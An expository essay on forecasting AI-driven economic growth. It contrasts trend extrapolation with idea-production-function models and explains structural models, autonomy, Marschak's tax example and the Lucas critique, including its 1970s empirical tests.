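# Structural and reduced-form forecasts of AI-driven growth, and the Lucas critique

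## Growth forecasts and the prospect of automated research

Economists forecast economic growth, the increase over time in what an economy produces, in two main ways. They either fit a curve to past growth and extend it, or model the mechanisms they think produce growth, such as investment and research, and work out where those lead. In the United States, the choice long made little difference because growth was steady. It matters now because artificial intelligence (AI) may take over much of the research that growth depends on.

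Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of several hundred. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the range at 0.1 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year over the next decade. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists fourteen forecasts from March 2023 to September 2025. The lowest, by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, is 0.07 points a year. The Penn Wharton Budget Model forecasts 0.15 and the bank Goldman Sachs 1.5. The two highest are 18, by the economists Korinek and Suh, and 30, by the research organisation Epoch AI. The other twelve are all 2.8 or lower. These forecasts are not strictly comparable, because Acemoglu's counts only productivity and the top two are total growth rates. AI's own contribution in those two would be two or three points lower.

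Forecasts at both the low and high ends come from explicit models. Acemoglu combined estimates of how many tasks AI will affect with estimates of the savings on each, and Epoch AI's model, GATE, links spending on computing power to the share of tasks that AI can do. Forecasts that use the same formula can still differ widely. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's forecast with one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who put different inputs into the same formula; their median, in Cunningham's list, is 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times his. Modelers also do not always adopt a model's output as their own forecast. GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, does not expect 30 percent growth in the US over the next ten years.

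Expert forecasts fall much nearer the low end. The median forecast in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* is US growth of 2.5 percent a year, compared with 2.0 percent in typical medium-run baselines and 1.7 percent in long-run ones. The Forecasting Research Institute and outside coauthors surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. When asked to assume rapid AI progress, the experts raised their forecast only to about 4 percent.

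People inside the AI industry often expect far more. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, cite Anthropic head Dario Amodei's figure of 10 to 15 percent a year. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, though they also show that an undergraduate growth model with innocuous-looking parameters can produce explosive growth. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that AI has had only a small effect on aggregate US productivity growth so far. This is weak evidence about growth in the 2030s, because the high forecasts depend on automation that has not happened yet.

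### The basic quantities

Output per person is gross domestic product (GDP, the market value of a year's production) divided by population. Its growth rate is the percentage change from one year to the next. Growth compounds, so small differences in the rate become large differences in the level over time. At 2 percent a year, output per person doubles in 35 years. Moll and Imas recommend forecasting the level first and then working out the growth rate it implies. Doubling in 15 years requires growth of 4.7 percent a year, and a tenfold increase in the same period requires 16.6 percent.

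A new technology might raise output once, to a path that is higher but no steeper, which economists call a level effect, or it might make the path steeper, which they call a growth effect. The two can look alike over a decade, because an economy grows faster while it is moving to a higher path.

Productivity is output per unit of input. Labour productivity is output per hour of work. Total factor productivity, which Acemoglu forecasts, is the part of output that neither labour nor capital (machines, buildings, software) accounts for. Economists usually treat it as a rough measure of technology. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the part that goes to the owners of capital.

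How automation affects all of these depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of machines to workers when workers become 1 percent more expensive relative to machines. When the elasticity is below one, the scarce input limits output. Suppose that machines and workers matter equally, and that one unit of each together make one unit of output. If the number of machines rises a hundredfold and the number of workers stays the same, output rises to 10 with an elasticity of one. With an elasticity of one half, it rises to only 1.98, and no number of machines can raise it above 2.

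Income also goes to the scarce input. The growth economist Chad Jones uses computers as an example in *AI and Economic Growth* (2025). The number of computers has grown rapidly, but the share of US GDP paid to them fell from about 3 percent to 2 percent over the last 25 years because their price fell faster than their quantity rose. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones describe this kind of production as having "weak links", which are essential tasks that are hard to improve and so hold back everything else.

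### The idea production function and the fitted trend

Most growth theory traces long-run growth in output per person to new ideas. The reason is that any number of people can use an idea at once. To equip a million workers with computers takes a million computers, as Jones puts it, while one new invention can make any number of workers more productive. What remains is to say how fast ideas arrive, and for that economists use an idea production function. A common form is

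growth of A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, and its growth is expressed as a proportional rate, such as 2 percent a year. R is research input, meaning the number of researchers or the equivalent in effort. The constant δ sets the scale.

The exponent λ gives the returns to having more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles that year's growth of technology, but if λ is below 1, growth less than doubles, for instance because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

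The exponent β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling the level of technology halves the growth that a fixed number of researchers produces. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers keeps growth constant regardless of how much has already been discovered. Aghion and colleagues write the same relation with λ equal to 1 and use φ as the exponent on technology, so β equals 1 − φ.

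Steady growth requires the two moving parts to cancel. R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β, which gives

growth of A = (λ / β) × growth of R

With λ = 1 and β = 2, values chosen only for easy arithmetic, technology grows at 2 percent a year when research input grows at 4 percent. If research input stays constant, technological growth fades towards zero. If a government doubles the research force once, after which it grows at 4 percent as before, technological growth jumps from 2 to 4 percent and then gradually falls back to 2, leaving technology about 41 percent better than it would otherwise have been (the square root of 2 is about 1.41).

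This is the characteristic result of semi-endogenous growth models. In a recent example, *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), saving and research intensity mainly determine how rich a country is in the long run, while population growth determines how fast it grows. Population growth matters because researchers are people. A country can move a larger share of its workers into research for a while, but the share cannot pass 100 percent, and once it stops rising, R can grow only as fast as the population.

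The fitted trend beside this is much simpler:

log of output per person in year t = a + g · t + error

The growth rate g is about 0.02 when estimated on US data. Jones notes that US income per person stayed close to a line rising 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electricity, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet all arrived in that period, but none moved income far from the line for long. Anyone who uses a mechanism-based model to forecast a sharp acceleration has to explain why AI would have a larger effect on growth than these technologies did.

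Forecasters can extend the trend line by holding g fixed, without a view on where growth comes from. If they use the idea production function instead, they hold δ, λ and β fixed and let growth change with research input. Loosely, the trend line is a reduced-form forecast and the idea production function is part of a structural one, though both terms have stricter definitions.

The two forecasts are identical as long as research input grows at a constant 4 percent. If research input starts to grow at 20 percent, the trend line still gives growth of 2 percent. The idea production function, with λ = 1 and β = 2 and with output per person rising in step with technology, gives about 4 percent after five years and 6.5 percent after ten, eventually approaching 10 percent. The function therefore implies that growth will rise above its trend, but the speed depends on the individual values of λ and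 β, and a century of steady growth reveals only their ratio. Values of 0.5 and 1 would fit the same history equally well, but growth would then reach only about 4 percent after ten years.

### Automated research as a change of regime

Research input could grow this fast if AI systems did the research. Human researchers take decades to raise and train, and in the long run their number follows the population. AI systems run on computer chips, and a company can buy more chips. AI Frontiers describes the resulting research workforce as scaling with computing power instead of population. This creates a feedback loop in which higher output pays for more machine researchers, who improve technology and raise output further. In the equation, R then depends on A instead of being set outside the model by demography.

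Economists use "regime" to mean the rules, technologies and constraints under which a body of data arose. Every year in the 150-year series comes from an economy in which research needed people at nearly every step. Automated research, meaning research done mainly by AI systems, would remove that constraint, so it would be a change of regime and not just another good invention.

AI might automate only part of research. Aghion and colleagues note that machines already took over many research tasks, from sequencing genomes to distributing papers, without growth exploding. In their model, if automation stops partway and the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is below one, the people who do the remaining tasks limit the pace of research. With β above zero, automation then has a level effect but doesn't raise long-run growth. If AI keeps taking over a constant fraction of the remaining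 tasks every year, long-run growth rises, and if machines take over every task, growth accelerates without limit. Jones takes seriously the possibility that AI is merely the latest big idea, one that keeps growth on its 2 percent trend for another 50 years, but he leans towards profound change over the next 25.

In late 2026, AI companies are partway through this transition. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the humans'. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, such as writing code and running an experiment. The median researcher by agent use used more than $600 of AI computation a day at list prices. Over a working year of 250 days that is about $150,000, which is comparable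 to a salary, so a firm can already buy a large amount of research effort without hiring anyone.

More than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and people still choose the research priorities and decide which results to pursue, so research input at OpenAI has not necessarily quadrupled. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that by November OpenAI's agents were completing 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours on their own, but failing 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models.

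Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work, Campbell (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The best outside estimate of the effect comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and credited much of the speed-up to AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Outsiders cannot retrace METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

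*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can carry out a whole research project. The agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the agents had never seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain. This result covers one technique and comes from an early version of the test, but it is consistent with OpenAI's own account of where people are still needed.

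All of this concerns research on AI, a small part of the research that raises output per person. There is less evidence from science at large, and it points to milder effects. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 600 scientists, found that AI saves them nearly 7 hours a week, most of which they spend on more research. The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, as one would expect if thinking of hypotheses and testing them are poor substitutes for each other.

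The constraint that kept research input in line with population has begun to loosen in a few companies but has hardly changed elsewhere. Nobody has data from an economy in which machines do most of the research. Forecasters who extend the 2 percent growth trend into such an economy assume that g will stay the same. Those who use an idea production function assume that δ, λ and β will stay the same, although economists estimated them from the work of human researchers. It is unclear whether the second assumption is any safer than the first.

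## What makes a model structural or reduced-form

A model is structural if its equations stay the same when something else in the economy changes. This definition goes back to a 1962 article by the economist Leonid Hurwicz, and under it a model is structural only relative to a class of changes. The same model might be structural with respect to a new tax but not a war. Forecasters who expect δ, λ and β to stay the same when research is automated are treating the idea production function as structural with respect to that change.

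According to *Structural VAR's* (Sims 2002), a model is structural with respect to a change if it specifies which of its parts the change alters and the altered model accurately describes what happens afterwards. Suppose one block of equations describes the central bank and another describes households and firms. To forecast the effect of a new monetary policy, an economist replaces the central bank's equations and keeps the others. The model is structural with respect to monetary policy if households and firms keep behaving as their equations describe under the new policy.

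Leamer (1985), in *Vector Autoregressions for Causal Inference?*, applies the definition to single parameters, calling a parameter structural if it is invariant under every modification of the system in a specified family. Leamer prefers "modification" to Hurwicz's "intervention" because nobody has to intervene. An economist can predict how extra supply affects a price whether the supply comes from government stockpiles or good weather. The definition therefore covers the automation of research, which no government adopted as a policy.

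Heckman (2023), in *Econometric Causality*, adds that whether a model is structural does not depend on its functional form or estimation method. It also does not depend on whether the model has one equation or hundreds. Leamer points out that forecasters cannot tell from a data set alone which of its features will survive a modification, so they also need an argument about how the world works.

### Reduced forms and Marschak's tax

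Every economic model takes some variables from outside, which economists call exogenous, and determines others itself, which they call endogenous. In the textbook definition that Haile (2021), in *Structural vs. Reduced Form*, defends, a reduced form gives the endogenous variables as functions of the exogenous ones and of influences that the economist cannot observe. Economists usually obtain it by solving a structural model. Take a market with these two equations, leaving out the unobserved influences:

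demand: Q = a − P

supply: Q = P − c

Q is the quantity sold, P the price, a the strength of demand (which might depend on incomes) and c the producers' costs. Setting demand equal to supply gives the reduced form:

P = (a + c) / 2 and Q = (a − c) / 2

When a is 100 and c is 20, the price is 60 and the quantity is 40. If higher incomes raise a to 110, the price rises to 65 and the quantity to 45. An economist could have learned these two formulas from past data and made the same forecast without knowing anything about supply and demand. Haile notes that a reduced form can answer questions about hypothetical changes, as long as the change doesn't alter the mapping from causes to outcomes.

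Taxing a previously untaxed good changes the reduced form, as Jacob Marschak argued in 1953. Heckman (1999) retells the argument in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*. If consumers pay a tax of 10 on top of the producers' price P, demand becomes Q = 100 − (P + 10) and supply stays as it was. Producers then receive 55, consumers pay 65 and the quantity falls to 35. The old reduced form cannot predict these values, because it has no term for a tax and the data behind it contain no taxes.

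Marschak concluded that a forecaster needs to know the structure only if it is going to change. If the same tax had been in force before, the forecaster could have looked up what happened then. If it had been in force at a different rate, the forecaster would have had to interpolate or extrapolate, but still would not have needed a theory of supply and demand.

Knowing the structure is also not enough by itself. Marschak's forecast depends on consumers responding to a price rise caused by the new tax as they do to any other price rise, which links the tax to past price changes. Heckman gives an example with no such link, in which a government begins to tax at random in an economy where everything used to be certain. If the uncertainty is unlike anything people have faced, past data contain no information about how they will respond.

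Marschak also saw that many questions can be answered with only part of the structure. Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, turns this into "Marschak's Maxim", the principle that economists should solve well-posed problems with minimal assumptions. They often need only a combination of structural parameters that the policy in question leaves unchanged, and this combination may be much easier to estimate than each parameter separately.

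### How economists use the words now

Current usage is looser. According to Heckman, "structural" now describes an explicit economic model with parameters to estimate, and "reduced form" has several conflicting meanings. Some economists use it for simple calculations motivated by an explicit model, others for effects measured in experiments or near-experiments without stating a model. More loosely still, people use "structural" to mean theory and "reduced form" to mean curve-fitting.

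Haile considers most current uses of "reduced form" wrong or incoherent, including its use for an equation that the researcher won't derive or justify. He divides empirical work into descriptive work, which establishes facts about the data, and structural work, which estimates features of the underlying process that should stay the same under the change being studied. A line fitted to past GDP is descriptive by this division. Calling it a reduced form in the strict sense implies that someone has at least a rough model from which the line follows.

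The loose contrast between structural and reduced-form models does more harm when it suggests that theory makes a model invariant. A fitted curve can still hold after a change that makes a theoretical model fail, and economists understood this before the word "structural" became common.

### Autonomy

In 1938 the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch called a relation autonomous if it holds regardless of what happens elsewhere in the economy. Trygve Haavelmo developed the idea in 1944 with the example of a car. A driver on a flat, dry road can measure very accurately how the car's top speed depends on the pressure on the throttle. This relation is enough for driving at a chosen speed, but it doesn't explain how the car works, and it may fail as soon as any working part changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics still hold when a part wears out, so they are far more autonomous.

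Autonomy is a matter of degree, which Haavelmo measured by the range of possible economies in which a relation would still hold. He called a relation confluent if it was derived by combining several others. A confluent relation can be no more autonomous than the relations it combines, and is usually less so, because it fails when any of them fails. The reduced form of the market above is confluent, so a change in either demand or supply behaviour alters both of its formulas. Even the demand equation is only relatively autonomous, since economists might derive it from something more basic about consumers.

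Haavelmo also distinguished a relation's autonomy, which is how well it would hold under changes that could happen, from its persistence, which depends on the changes that do happen. The relation between throttle and speed will persist if the driver never leaves the flat road and nothing in the car wears out. A long record of stability is therefore good evidence of autonomy only for the kinds of change that occurred during that period.

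### Mechanism, choice and invariance

When economists praise a model as structural, they may mean that it has a mechanism, that it derives from individual choices, or that it is invariant. A model can have any one of these properties without the others.

*Building a Structural Model* (2016) adopts a definition of a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they are responsible for a phenomenon. A population projection has a mechanism in this sense. Demographers take the number of people of each age, apply birth and death rates, and work out next year's numbers. The projection does not model people's choices. It works well for a baby boom moving up the age groups, but it fails if parents start to want fewer children.

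Sims proposes calling a model "behavioral" if every parameter has an interpretation in terms of behaviour, and he keeps "structural" for Hurwicz's meaning. He gives examples of models that are one but not the other. Some real business cycle models derive booms and recessions from explicit economic behaviour but contain no monetary or fiscal policy, and he sees no interesting intervention for which they are structural. Some statistical models of monetary policy describe the private sector with equations that nobody has interpreted individually, but they are at least meant to be structural, because economists replace their policy equations while keeping the rest.

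A randomised drug trial can establish invariance with even less theory. Doctors may learn from one that a drug lowers blood pressure, without knowing why, and rely on the result for similar patients. Haile counts such a result as both descriptive and structural.

A forecaster needs invariance, and the other two properties are reasons to expect it. Knowing the mechanism helps the forecaster see what a relation depends on, and so whether a given change will affect it. Modelling people's choices helps when they would respond to the change by behaving differently, which is the case the Lucas critique concerns. *Building a Structural Model* calls a model structural only if it agrees with economic theory and is stable under a large class of changes. This is stricter than Hurwicz's definition, under which the drug trial would qualify.

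### Deriving long-run growth from the idea production function

The idea production function shows how a reduced form can hold for a long time and still depend on a particular regime. Write g for the growth rate of technology, so that g = δ · R^λ · A^(−β). As research input R grows it pushes g up, and as technology A grows it pushes g down:

growth rate of g = λ × (growth of R) − β × g

Now suppose that population grows at rate n, that a constant share of people do research, and that only people do research. R then grows at n as well. If g is above λn/β, the right-hand side is negative and g falls. If g is below λn/β, it rises. In the long run it settles at

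g = λn / β

This is a reduced form in the strict sense, because it expresses the outcome using only fixed parameters and population growth, which comes from outside the model. The level of technology, the number of researchers and the constant δ no longer appear.

It also illustrates Marschak's maxim well. If λ/β is one half and population growth falls from 4 to 2 percent, long-run technological growth falls from 2 to 1 percent, and a forecaster can work this out without knowing λ or β individually. (Actual population growth is much lower; these values keep the arithmetic simple.) To work out how long the fall takes, the forecaster does need λ. Near the long-run value, the gap between g and that value shrinks at a rate of λn a year. With n at 2 percent, half the gap closes in about 35 years if λ is 1, but in about 69 years if λ is 0.5.

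The formula is confluent in Haavelmo's sense, since it combines the idea production function with assumptions about who does research, and each assumption can fail separately. Suppose that research input has been growing at 4 percent a year, with 1 point coming from population growth and 3 from a rising share of people in research. Technology then grows at 2 percent, as before. Once the share stops rising, growth gradually falls towards 0.5 percent. The 2 percent trend would end even though the idea production function had not changed and no machine had done any research.

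If machines do research, R no longer has to grow with population, and λn/β no longer gives the long-run growth rate. A more general solution of the same equation still holds for any path of R, whether people or computer chips supply the effort. Each year's research adds βδR^λ to A^β, so the level of technology depends on accumulated past research effort. This solution is a reduced form only while R is determined outside the model. Once R depends on A, forecasters have to solve for both together.

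### Applying the definitions to trends and scaling laws

**A constant 2 percent trend** has only the calendar year on its right-hand side. The passing of time does not cause growth, so strictly the trend is a description of the data. It can also be what remains of a reduced form when every outside cause follows a steady path. If n, λ and β never change, λn/β is a fixed number. Haavelmo asked what economists gain from a system of equations if its solution is that everything stays constant. For growth, they learn that changes in n, λ or β would change the trend.

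The trend still has a claim to be structural, because people who extend it can argue from its long record that major new technologies don't change it. But they also need a reason to put AI in the same class as electricity, and the record can't provide one, because humans did the research throughout the period it covers.

**A hyperbola from a population model.** Suppose that technology grows in proportion to the number of people, because more people have more ideas, and that population always grows until it has used up the extra output, which keeps it proportional to technology. The growth rate of population is then proportional to population itself. Its path is a hyperbola:

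population = k / (T − t)

Here t is the year, k is a constant and T is the date at which population would become infinite. Population doubles whenever the time left until T halves. If T is 100 years away, the first doubling takes 50 years and the next takes 25.

Someone who didn't know this model could fit the same hyperbola to population data and make the same forecast. Both forecasts fail when richer parents start to have fewer children, as they did in the twentieth century. Deriving the curve from a model doesn't prevent this failure, but it makes the failure easier to interpret, because an economist can drop the assumption about births and keep the one about ideas.

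An AI scaling law gives a model's prediction error as a function of its size and the amount of data and computing power used to train it. The law is not derived from a model of people's choices, and researchers have no settled explanation for its form, so in the loose sense it is entirely reduced-form. But developers estimate scaling laws by experiment, training models of sizes they choose and measuring the errors. This is a good reason to treat the law as structural with respect to changes of scale, as long as the training method and the type of data stay the same. A better training method can shift the whole curve.

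Extending a scaling law far beyond the largest model in the data adds an assumption about the law's shape. Heckman notes the same weakness in Marschak's tax example. Marschak assumed that supply and demand were straight lines, so a few observations were enough to determine them at every price. If they were curved, he would need data from the range of prices that the tax produces. A graph of the best AI performance in each year is much less autonomous than a scaling law, because it combines the effects of scale, training methods and investment, and a change in any of these can change its slope.

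**The idea production function.** The exponents summarise the results of research without modelling how researchers choose projects or make discoveries. Economists often treat ordinary production functions in a similar way, as technical limits on what firms can do. That is reasonable for a steel mill, because the chemistry does not depend on who owns the mill, but it is less clearly reasonable for research. If rival firms duplicate each other's work because they keep secrets, a change in patent law could alter λ.

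Growth economists freely move the equation from one model to another, which makes it autonomous in one sense of the word. A discussion in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* attributes this sense to the economist Tjalling Koopmans and contrasts it with Frisch's original meaning, that some feature of the economy stays the same when other things change. That the equation is convenient for modelers is no evidence that it is autonomous in Frisch's sense.

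To use the equation for automated research, a forecaster has to decide where AI enters it. AI agents could count as extra researchers and raise R. They could make human researchers more productive and raise δ, or they could change λ if a thousand copies of one model duplicate each other's work more than a thousand people do. Even if they only raise R, the forecaster needs to know how much human work an agent's workday is equivalent to. At OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent workdays to each human workday, total research input is 4.1 times the human input if an agent's day is worth as much as a person's, but only 1.31 times if it is worth a tenth as much. The forecaster can't settle these questions with estimates of λ and β from human research.

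Marschak's tax forecast needed a similar link to past experience, and so do forecasts of demand for a product that nobody has bought yet. Heckman describes Kelvin Lancaster's solution, which treats a new product as a new bundle of characteristics that existing products already have. Economists who model AI as additional researchers do much the same, since they treat machine research as more of what human researchers already do. How closely the two match is an empirical question about AI systems, and fitting the history of human research better would not answer it.

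## The Lucas critique and the tests of it

A fitted relationship can fail because people respond to a change by behaving differently. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas argued that this made the leading economic models of the day useless for choosing policies. The models consisted of separate equations for consumption, investment, wages and prices, fitted mostly to data from after 1947. To evaluate a policy, economists put future tax rates or interest rates into the equations and calculated the resulting output and prices.

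*Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) traces Lucas's worry back to Frisch's work on autonomy, and Lucas pointed to Marschak as a forerunner. But Marschak thought that few policies would change the structure of the economy, whereas Lucas concluded that any change of policy does.

### The argument step by step

Lucas starts from the idea that the equations in such a model summarise people's decision rules. A consumption equation, for example, describes how much households spend at each level of income.

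A sensible decision rule depends on what people expect. A household that receives a one-off bonus does best to save most of it and spend it over many years. If the same amount comes as a permanent raise, the household's income this year is the same, but it can spend nearly all of the raise every year.

People also form expectations about government policy. If a government starts cutting taxes in every recession, incomes will follow a new pattern, and households that notice will change how much of a tax cut they spend.

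The equations therefore shift when policy changes. Lucas argues that economists who hold them fixed assume that people's views about future shocks stay the same when the true behaviour of those shocks changes.

Lucas's conclusion follows from his premises, so critics have mostly disputed the premises or the size of the effect. People may not notice a new policy, or may act out of habit instead of working out what is best for them. They may also adjust so little that a forecaster can ignore the change.

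In formal terms, the economists whom Lucas criticised described the economy like this:

next state = F(state, policy, θ, shock)

The state of the economy includes output, prices and the stock of capital. θ (theta) is a list of parameters, such as the share of extra income that households spend. Economists estimated θ from past data, then simulated different policy paths with θ fixed.

Lucas replaces the path with a rule:

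policy = G(state, ρ, shock)

Here ρ (rho) stands for the parameters of the rule, such as how far a central bank raises interest rates when inflation rises by one point. Because people adapt to the rule, θ depends on ρ:

next state = F(state, policy, θ(ρ), shock)

A new rule therefore affects the economy both directly and by changing θ. Simulations with a fixed θ leave out the change in θ.

To forecast the effects of a new rule, economists need to know the function θ(ρ). They can derive it if they know what people want, what technology allows and how people form expectations. Many later models therefore start from "deep" parameters, which describe preferences and technology and which economists assume stay the same when the rule changes. Lucas favoured rational expectations, the assumption that people's forecasts match the true probabilities given what they know. Goutsmedt and colleagues point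 out that this assumption is separate from the critique, so someone can accept the critique and model expectations in another way.

Lucas's simplest example is consumption. Suppose households spend the average income they expect in the long run, and income has always drifted unpredictably, with temporary ups and downs on top. Their best estimate of long-run income is then a weighted average of past incomes. An economist can fit the resulting consumption equation well without knowing why it works.

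Now the government announces a permanent supplement of $100 a year. Households raise their spending by $100 at once. The fitted equation implies a slower response, because in the past a rise in income was often partly temporary. Suppose that households discount the future at about 5 percent a year and give each year's income 60 percent of the weight of the year after it. The equation then implies that spending is $43 higher in the first year, $66 higher in the second and $79 higher in the third than it would have been without the supplement.

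This error fades with time, but others don't. If everyone knows that the supplement will grow by 2 percent a year, households raise their spending by 1.61 times the current supplement because they expect larger supplements later. With the same illustrative values, the fitted equation predicts an increase that settles at 0.97 times the current supplement.

### The investment tax credit

An investment tax credit lets firms deduct part of the price of new machines from their tax bills. Governments can offer one temporarily in a recession to persuade firms to buy sooner. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of tax policies on investment, and Lucas considered their work among the best in the field. But they assumed that firms regarded every tax change as permanent, and firms that expect a credit to last have no reason to bring purchases forward to claim it.

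Lucas's calculation depends on what it costs a firm to use a machine for one year. If a machine costs $100 and depreciates 15 percent a year, and the firm's cost of capital is 14 percent a year, then after a year the purchase has cost the firm $114, counting the return it could have earned elsewhere. The firm still has 85 percent of a machine, worth $85, so the year's use has cost it $29.

A 10 percent credit lowers the price to $90. If the credit is still in force next year, it also lowers the value of the used machine, because buyers can get new ones for $90. The table gives the cost of a year's use in five situations. It leaves out the tax on profits, which scales all the effects equally.

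| Credit this year | Credit expected next year | Cost of purchase by next year | Value of what is left | Cost of a year's use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $114.00 | $85.00 | $29.00 |
| 10% | 10%, permanently | $102.60 | $76.50 | $26.10 |
| 10% | None | $102.60 | $85.00 | $17.60 |
| None | 10%, for certain | $114.00 | $76.50 | $37.50 |
| None | 10%, with a one-in-five chance | $114.00 | $83.30 | $30.70 |

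In Lucas's model, the amount of capital that firms want changes in proportion to this cost. A permanent credit lowers it by $2.90. Suppose instead that the government offers the credit every other year and everyone knows this. A year's use then costs $17.60 in years with the credit and $37.50 in years without it, when firms put off purchases because machines are about to become cheaper. Switching the credit on therefore lowers the cost by $19.90, about 7 times as much as the standard method assumes.

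In Lucas's more realistic case, the credit lasts one year on average and then stays off for an average of five. Firms without the credit have a one-in-five chance of getting it the next year. Switching it on lowers the cost from $30.70 to $17.60. This $13.10 drop is about 4.5 times the standard figure. Lucas thought that a better treatment of delays in investment would probably reduce the effect somewhat, but he still expected the stimulus to be several times the standard estimate.

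These figures apply only where firms know the rule. The United States introduced an investment tax credit in 1962. To assess its effects accurately, an economist would have to work out what rule firms thought the government was following. Lucas thought this was difficult, perhaps impossible, because the policy was new.

### The Phillips curve

The Phillips curve is a pattern in past data in which high inflation goes with low unemployment. Many economists of the time thought it meant that governments could choose to accept higher inflation in return for lower unemployment. Lucas explained how the pattern could arise even if higher inflation could not lower unemployment permanently. In his model, a producer sees the price of its own product but not the general price level. When its price rises unexpectedly, the producer cannot tell whether demand for its product has gone up or all prices are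 rising, so it raises output a little in case demand has gone up.

How much a producer raises output after a surprise rise in its price depends on past experience. If the general price level has been as hard to predict as relative prices, the producer's best guess is that half of the rise reflects demand for its own product. If the variance of the general price level triples, the best guess falls to a quarter, and the response of output halves. If the government raises inflation permanently, producers come to expect it and output returns to normal. Yet data from a period of steady policy would still show a stable trade-off between inflation and output.

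### Short-run forecasts and changes in technology

Lucas accepted that the models forecast well over short periods and expected them to improve. He thought they did so because forecasters did not really treat θ as fixed. Forecasters ignored old data, re-estimated their equations often and corrected them for recent errors.

These habits work well if θ drifts. Suppose θ follows a random walk, meaning that it changes each year by a random amount that averages zero. If the typical yearly change is 0.1, today's value is typically off by 0.1 after one year and by 0.5 after 25 years, and the typical error keeps growing without limit. Forecasts for next year can then be accurate while long-run simulations are worthless, so a good record of predicting next year's GDP is weak support for a 30-year growth forecast made with the same equations.

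There are exceptions even in the short run. If a government announces that an income tax surcharge is temporary, households immediately spend a larger share of their after-tax income, so forecasts that use the old share are wrong.

Lucas also saw limits to what a better model could do. He argued that forecasters can predict people's responses only when they can be fairly confident that they and those people have the same view of future shocks. He doubted that any conceivable model could forecast the result of a series of government decisions with no announced pattern. Structural forecasts of AI-driven growth face a similar problem because people have no settled view of what automated research would bring, so the modeler has to guess what they will expect.

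Lucas adds in footnote 9 that not all parameter drift comes from changed decision rules. He writes that shifts in production functions due to technological change are probably well described by a random walk.

The footnote matters for growth forecasts because the idea production function is a production function, and automated research is a change in technology. The critique, as Lucas stated it, covers how people respond to a change, such as how much they save once they expect faster growth. It gives no reason to think that δ, λ or β would either change or stay the same when machines do the research. Models built on deep parameters do not solve this problem, because they treat technology parameters as invariant.

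A random walk is also a doubtful description of automated research. Under a random walk, the best forecast of a parameter is its current value, because the parameter is as likely to rise as to fall. Automated research could arrive as one large change, and forecasters can predict something about its direction. To argue that automated research would break a fitted growth trend, forecasters need Haavelmo's broader idea of autonomy, which covers changes in technology as well as in expectations.

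### What caused the inflation of the 1970s

Lucas wrote his paper in 1973, shortly before the United States had high inflation and high unemployment together, or stagflation. Inflation reached 12 percent in December 1974, and unemployment 9 percent in 1975. In 1979 Lucas and Thomas Sargent called the outcome "econometric failure on a grand scale", recalling that models of the late 1960s had predicted 4 percent unemployment at 4 percent inflation.

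Goutsmedt and colleagues collected replies from economists who had built or defended the kind of models Lucas criticized. Goutsmedt and colleagues distinguish between Lucas's paper as advice on how to build models and as an explanation of stagflation. The model builders mostly accepted that policy can change the structure of the economy, but they denied that this was what had happened in the 1970s.

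Lawrence Klein, who had helped to build the Wharton model of the US economy, blamed the prices of food and oil. When he simulated an ordinary fiscal shock with the model, he got the usual trade-off between inflation and unemployment, but a simulated jump in food or fuel prices raised both. Klein said that economists had neglected energy because it made up only a tiny share of national output. By mid-1975 he and his colleagues had a larger model that included energy and agriculture and handled the inflation better.

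Otto Eckstein, a founder of the competing DRI model, simulated six shocks and ranked their effects. The energy crisis contributed most to both inflation and unemployment, followed by the sharp rise in farm prices. Fiscal policy contributed least to inflation. In 1983 Eckstein concluded that changes in policy regime were minor sources of structural change and of forecasting error.

Alan Blinder tested the Phillips curve more directly. If expectations had changed, the coefficients linking current inflation to past inflation should have changed too, but he found no evidence that they had. The old curve had failed, but economists quickly repaired it by adding variables such as oil prices. Stanley Fischer considered the critique correct in theory but complained that it had triumphed without detailed empirical support.

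Blinder's result is the most useful of these because it bears directly on whether behaviour changed. Eckstein's ranking comes from simulations with the kind of model Lucas distrusted, so it cannot show that the model's equations stayed the same. However, Lucas and Sargent did not show that changed expectations caused the failure.

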